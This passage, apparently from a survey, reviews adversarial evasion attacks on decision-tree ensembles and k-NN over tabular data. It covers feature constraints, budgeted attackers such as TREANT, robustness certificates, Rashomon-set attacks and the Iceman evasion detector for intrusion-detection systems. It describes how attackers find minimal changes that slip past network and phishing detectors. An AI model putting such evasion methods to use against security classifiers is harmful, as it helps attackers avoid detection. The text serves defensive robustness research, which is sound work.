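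The methods that trained quickly tended to produce models that were slow to verify. Forests trained with GROOT or robust splitting took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while worst-case boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not be the only cause. Verification time also affects how long it takes to choose good settings, because many candidate models must be trained and verified. The paper says that no training method is designed for fast verification, but large-spread ensembles, published two years earlier, were.

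Adversarial training also remains in use, as in the 2026 experiments on boosted trees in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, described earlier.

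## Whether the nearest cell is one an attacker could reach

The attacks, certificates and training methods described so far measure an attacker's effort with a norm. This is reasonable for images, since all pixels have the same unit and a small change to each leaves the picture looking the same. But most forests work on tables, where one column may hold an age, another an income and a third a marital status. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on such data in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, and pointed out that a norm measures only numerical closeness. Changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters a single feature, and the changed record still counts as an adversarial example under the robustness radius, even though the lender would be right to reject the new application.

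### Units

Rescaling a feature can change which cell is nearest. Take the single tree from the account of exact attacks, with the input (4, 4), and suppose x2 is a length in centimetres. The table shows how recording x2 in millimetres instead affects the three leaves labelled +.

| Leaf | Region in centimetres | Gaps, cm | ℓ∞, cm | Gaps, mm | ℓ∞, mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | x1 up to 5, x2 above 9 | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 50 | 50 |
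| C | x1 in (5, 8], x2 up to 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 10 | 10 |
| E | x1 above 8 | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 0 | 4 |

The nearest adversarial cell changes from C to E, and the same happens in ℓ1 and ℓ2. The tree still gives every object the same label as before, because its thresholds scale with the data.

For k-NN, rescaling can change the classifier as well. If a 1-NN rule stores (0, 2) with the label + and (3, 0) with the label −, the input (0, 0) is closer to the + example. Doubling every x2 value moves that example to a distance of 4, so the rule then labels the input −.

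Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, as Yang and colleagues did, puts the features in uniform units but doesn't make equal changes equally hard for an attacker. If the highest earner in a dataset makes 10 million dollars and the lowest income is zero, an ℓ∞ change of 0.01 allows anyone's income to change by up to 100,000 dollars.

### Limits on one feature and links between several

An attacker usually can't change a date of birth. An age must be a whole number in a plausible range, and a count in a server's log may only be able to rise. Each of these rules restricts one feature separately, so the permitted inputs form a box, except that some features must also be whole numbers. The interval for a feature that can't change contains only its current value, and the interval for one that can only rise starts at its current value.

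Such limits hardly complicate an attack on trees. The overlap of a leaf's box with the permitted box is also a box, so the attacker can still compute the distance one feature at a time. In the example above, with x2 in centimetres, suppose x2 can only rise. Leaf C is then out of reach, and the ℓ∞ radius grows from 1 to 4. If x1 cannot change, only B remains, at a distance of 5. Features restricted to whole numbers are easy too, because the attacker takes the nearest whole number in each interval and discards the leaf if an interval has none. The pairwise test for leaf tuples still works if the permitted box is added to the boxes that must overlap.

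For a Voronoi cell, limits on individual features add a few linear constraints to a program that already has hundreds. Requiring features to be whole numbers makes the problem harder, because the nearest point of a cell with slanted boundaries may have fractional features, and rounding them can move the point out of the cell. The attacker therefore needs to solve a mixed-integer program.

The pairwise test can fail when features are linked. Suppose x1 is the smallest packet in a network connection and x2 the largest, so x1 ≤ x2. One tree has a leaf for x1 > 5 and another has a leaf for x2 ≤ 3. The two leaves overlap, and each contains some inputs that obey the link, but no input in both leaves obeys it, since x1 would have to be above 5 and at most 3. The pairwise test therefore accepts a leaf tuple that no real connection can reach. The test can also fail with categories. If a colour must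 be red, green or blue, three leaves that each exclude a different colour overlap in pairs, but no colour is in all three.

Under a linear link, the attacker has to solve a linear or quadratic program to measure the distance to a leaf tuple. Attacking k-NN already requires such a program for each Voronoi cell, so the link only adds one more slanted constraint. The outward search on a forest's grid would still work in principle, because the straight line between two permitted inputs contains only permitted inputs, but it would need one program per box. A link such as "rate equals bytes divided by duration" is not linear, and handling it would take further work for both kinds of classifier.

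### Prices instead of distances

Suppose each unit of change to a feature carries a penalty, which may be larger for an increase than for a decrease. The attacker then replaces the gap in each feature with its penalty and adds the penalties up. This works for boxes with any penalty function for each feature, and it fits the mixed-integer program for forests, whose weights are computed in advance. For Voronoi cells, the penalties must keep the problem convex.

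*TREANT*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, limits the attacker differently, with a budget and a set of rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values the feature must have for the rule to apply, the range of amounts the attacker may add to it, and a fixed amount that each use deducts from the budget. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and repeat them until the budget runs out.

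*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) gives a small example. A tree labels the input (6, 8) as −, but would label it + if x1 were at most 5. The attacker has a budget of 10 and two rules for changing the input. Each use of the first rule lowers x1 by up to 1 and takes 5 from the budget, while each use of the second raises x2 by up to 1 and takes 4. Both rules apply to (6, 8). Using the first rule once gives (5, 8), which the tree labels +.

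The attacker can afford the first rule twice, the second rule twice, or each rule once. The reachable inputs are therefore

- x1 from 4 to 6 with x2 = 8,
- x1 from 5 to 6 with x2 from 8 to 9, and
- x1 = 6 with x2 from 8 to 10.

Each sequence of rules within the attacker's budget gives a box, but the union of these boxes is staircase-shaped and not convex. The cell methods still apply if the attacker checks each box separately, though the number of sequences grows quickly with the budget.

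The exhaustive attack in *TREANT* works in much the same way. It applies every rule that the attacker's budget allows, cuts the resulting interval at the ensemble's thresholds and tries one value from each piece. This is feasible for the small rule sets in the experiments.

In the census records, a divorced person can claim never to have married, which uses 1 unit of the attacker's budget. Lowering their stated education by one level uses 20 units, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100. The largest budget was 120. In the credit records, a small change to the repayment status, the September bill or the credit limit uses 10 units. Calzavara and colleagues chose the features after looking at which ones mattered and how their values were distributed. They also used their own judgement to set the number of units for each change, so the results describe these particular attackers.

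On wine data, an attacker with half the largest budget reduced the ROC AUC of ordinary boosted trees by at least 25.8% and that of ordinary random forests by at least 15.5%. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next table compares three defences against an attacker with the largest budget. Adversarial boosting adds altered examples in each round of training.

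| Data | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | Forest of TREANT trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | .793 | .528 | .887 |
| Wine | .732 | .544 | .801 |
| Credit | .622 | .613 | .744 |

TREANT trains against the rules that limit the attacker. If the attacker could send an example to either side of a split, training counts the side with the higher loss. It then constrains later splits so that the attacker gains nothing by switching sides. Accuracy would have been a misleading measure on the credit data, where 78% of examples share one label, because always predicting that label is slightly more accurate than either rival method under attack.

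The 2020 work on program analysis also presents TreeCert, a tool that certifies single trees. It translates the tree and the attacker into one program and computes a set that contains every input the attacker could reach. A single box would also include inputs the attacker could not reach. In the example, the smallest box around the staircase includes (4, 10), which would take 18 units when the budget is 10. TreeCert therefore counts how often the attacker uses each rule and can track linear relations between such quantities. Where an exact calculation was possible, its upper bound on the error under attack was at most 0.02 too high. Extending it to forests would mean translating every tree and combining their outputs, which Calzavara and colleagues left to future work.

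Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe an attack by Kireev and colleagues that turns the valid records into a graph. Each link is a change the attacker could make, weighted by its real cost in money, and the attack searches for the cheapest path to a record with a different label. This resembles an outward search that uses monetary cost instead of distance.

### Two studies of security classifiers

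*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) gives the strongest evidence that limits on features can protect a forest. Its detectors score summaries of network connections and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold, which is set so that about 1% of harmless connections trigger an alarm. The random forest had 100 trees, and the XGBoost model had 300 trees of depth 8.

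An attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets the attacker's machine sends. The server's replies, the protocol and various flags stayed fixed. Counts had to remain whole numbers, and every minimum, mean and maximum had to stay in order. The study measured changes on a logarithmic scale, in units of standard deviation. A budget of 0.2 lets a typical feature roughly double, and a budget of 0.5 lets it grow fivefold.

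With up to 200 connections per type of attack in each of five runs, a mixed-integer program gave these shares of malicious connections that no permitted change could hide:

| Budget | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The ranges reflect connections that the solver left undecided. There were 49 of these in all the runs together, and 55 confirmed evasions.

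*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, from July 2026, suggests the opposite. It let attacks change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations and did not require the altered records to be valid. Its robustness index is the accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3. The table shows the index for two black-box attacks.

| Dataset | Forest: no attack | Forest: Square | Forest: HopSkipJump | XGBoost: no attack | XGBoost: Square | XGBoost: HopSkipJump |
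|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | .977 | .793 | .805 | .981 | .362 | .653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network) | .964 | .184 | .844 | .974 | .299 | .806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (network) | .998 | .482 | .517 | .998 | .460 | .516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (network) | .998 | .492 | .619 | .999 | .438 | .894 |

Retraining with added Square Attack examples, equal in number to a quarter of the training set, raised XGBoost's index against that attack from .372 to .755 on the phishing data. The forest's index rose from .184 to .340 on UNSW-NB15 but fell from .769 to .720 on the phishing data, perhaps because the added examples used the full budget of 0.3.

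These numbers are neither an upper nor a lower bound on a real attacker's success. Real attackers have fewer options than the simulated one, but Square Attack had only 150 queries per input and may have missed adversarial examples. Some of the successful changes must be impossible in practice. The phishing features mostly take two or three values. A yes-or-no feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so it can move by no more than 0.15, to a value that no web page has. That move can cross a threshold close to 0 or 1, but not one halfway between them.

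The two studies are compatible, and the near-perfect scores in the first are also compatible with the tiny radii on benchmarks. Boosted trees on MNIST had an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.014, but the attack could move all 784 pixels in either direction. In the forest of three voting trees, the input (4, 4) has a radius of 2 when both features can change. If x2 cannot change, T3 always votes − and T1 and T2 never both vote +, so no adversarial example exists at any distance and the radius is infinite.

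The November study similarly suggests that many of the trees' tests use features the attacker cannot change, but it did not verify this. Running the exact program with all 82 features free to change would test it directly. Other differences may also matter. The detectors found almost every unaltered attack, so the classes were easy to separate, and the attacker had to push the score below a threshold chosen to catch nearly all attacks. The July study used different data and models and also counted harmless records that became false alarms.

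### Certificates that cover impossible changes

A common objection to this line of work is that the smallest change is unrealistic, since no real attacker would move 25 features by 0.03 each. This is a good objection to attacks, because an adversarial example that nobody could produce doesn't show that the classifier is unsafe in use.

This objection is weaker against certificates, because a guarantee that no change within some limit alters the prediction still holds if some of those changes are impossible. The November study checked eight identities that hold for every real connection, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Between 74% and 93% of the altered connections broke an identity that involved a changed feature. The exact program didn't enforce these identities either, so its certificates cover more inputs than any attacker could produce within the same limits.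 Repeating the heuristic attacks with the identities enforced made no significant difference to detection.

However, a certificate for unrestricted changes may be far too low when the attacker is restricted. In the example where x2 can only rise, the certificate is at most 1, while the real radius is 4.

The argument also holds only if the larger set contains what attackers actually do, and a small ball around x often doesn't. Someone who rewrites a phishing page may completely change its length, links and address with little effort. A different kind of network attack is even further from x. When the November study left one family of attacks out of the training data, the forest detected on average only 76.2% of that family's connections and XGBoost 40.2%, and the attackers had not searched for the nearest cell.

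### Attacks that must fool several trees

An attacker may also face a classifier other than the one they studied. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026, first posted in 2025), Hsu, Chen and colleagues looked at the many trees that fit the same data almost equally well. For each of six datasets, they collected between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees of depth at most five. They attacked the best tree with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 and tested the others on the altered inputs.

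Switching to another tree can lower the error rate on the altered inputs by at most the share of those inputs on which the two trees disagree. If the attacked tree gets 70% wrong and another tree disagrees with it on 10%, the other tree gets at least 60% wrong. In the experiments, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on unaltered data tended to resist the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four datasets. On the other two datasets, some trees resisted the attack even though they agreed with the attacked tree on all the unaltered data. This is possible because two trees can separate the same examples with thresholds in different places.

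On three datasets with yes-or-no features, changing one feature per input lowered accuracy by at least 60 percentage points for all but one of the single decision trees. Some of these changes may produce inputs that cannot occur. For example, if one feature records whether a person is 30 or younger and another whether they are 40 or younger, changing only the first can describe someone who is both 30 or younger and over 40.

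Hsu and colleagues then let the attacker target up to ten trees at once by searching all their joint decision regions (the leaf tuples of earlier sections). The attack did less damage to each tree as it targeted more trees. In the forest of three voting trees, no attack from (4, 4) can turn every vote to +, although turning two votes takes a change of only 2.

They regard the exponential search as a further protection and know of no efficient method for attacking several trees at once. But the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues can express this problem if its misclassification constraint requires every tree to be wrong instead of a majority. The problem is still NP-complete, because the trees built from a 3-SAT formula all vote + only when the formula is true, but ten shallow trees are a small problem for solvers that handle hundreds. The scarcity of joint adversarial examples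 is a better defence than the difficulty of finding them, though each extra tree that an organisation releases makes its training data easier to reconstruct.

### Flagging inputs near known violations

A defender can try to recognise altered inputs instead of making the classifier more robust. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani do this with the verifier VoTE in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. VoTE normally stops at the first misclassified box near an example. Their detector, Iceman, makes it continue and stores all such boxes around the training and validation examples. For a new input, Iceman finds the features whose values fall inside the stored intervals for the opposite class and adds up their importance. It then compares the total with a threshold to decide whether to flag the input.

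Storing each feature's intervals separately loses the information about which intervals belong to the same box. If one stored box has both features between 0 and 1 and another has both between 5 and 6, the point (0.5, 5.5) falls within a stored interval for each feature but lies in neither box.

Iceman nevertheless reached 98% to 100% accuracy on four datasets of network and vehicle traffic. OC-Score, which looks for unusual combinations of leaves, ranged from 50% to 98%, and forests trained with GROOT ranged from 74% to 100%. Iceman was also 5 to 115 times as fast as OC-Score, after preparation that took between 33 minutes and about two and a half hours.

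The tests were favourable to Iceman, though. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani permitted the same changes in preparation and in testing, between 0.0001 and 0.005 of a feature's range, and tuned the threshold separately for each dataset. Their method allows a different limit for each feature, but they did not test this. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could make larger changes or look for adversarial cells outside the stored intervals.
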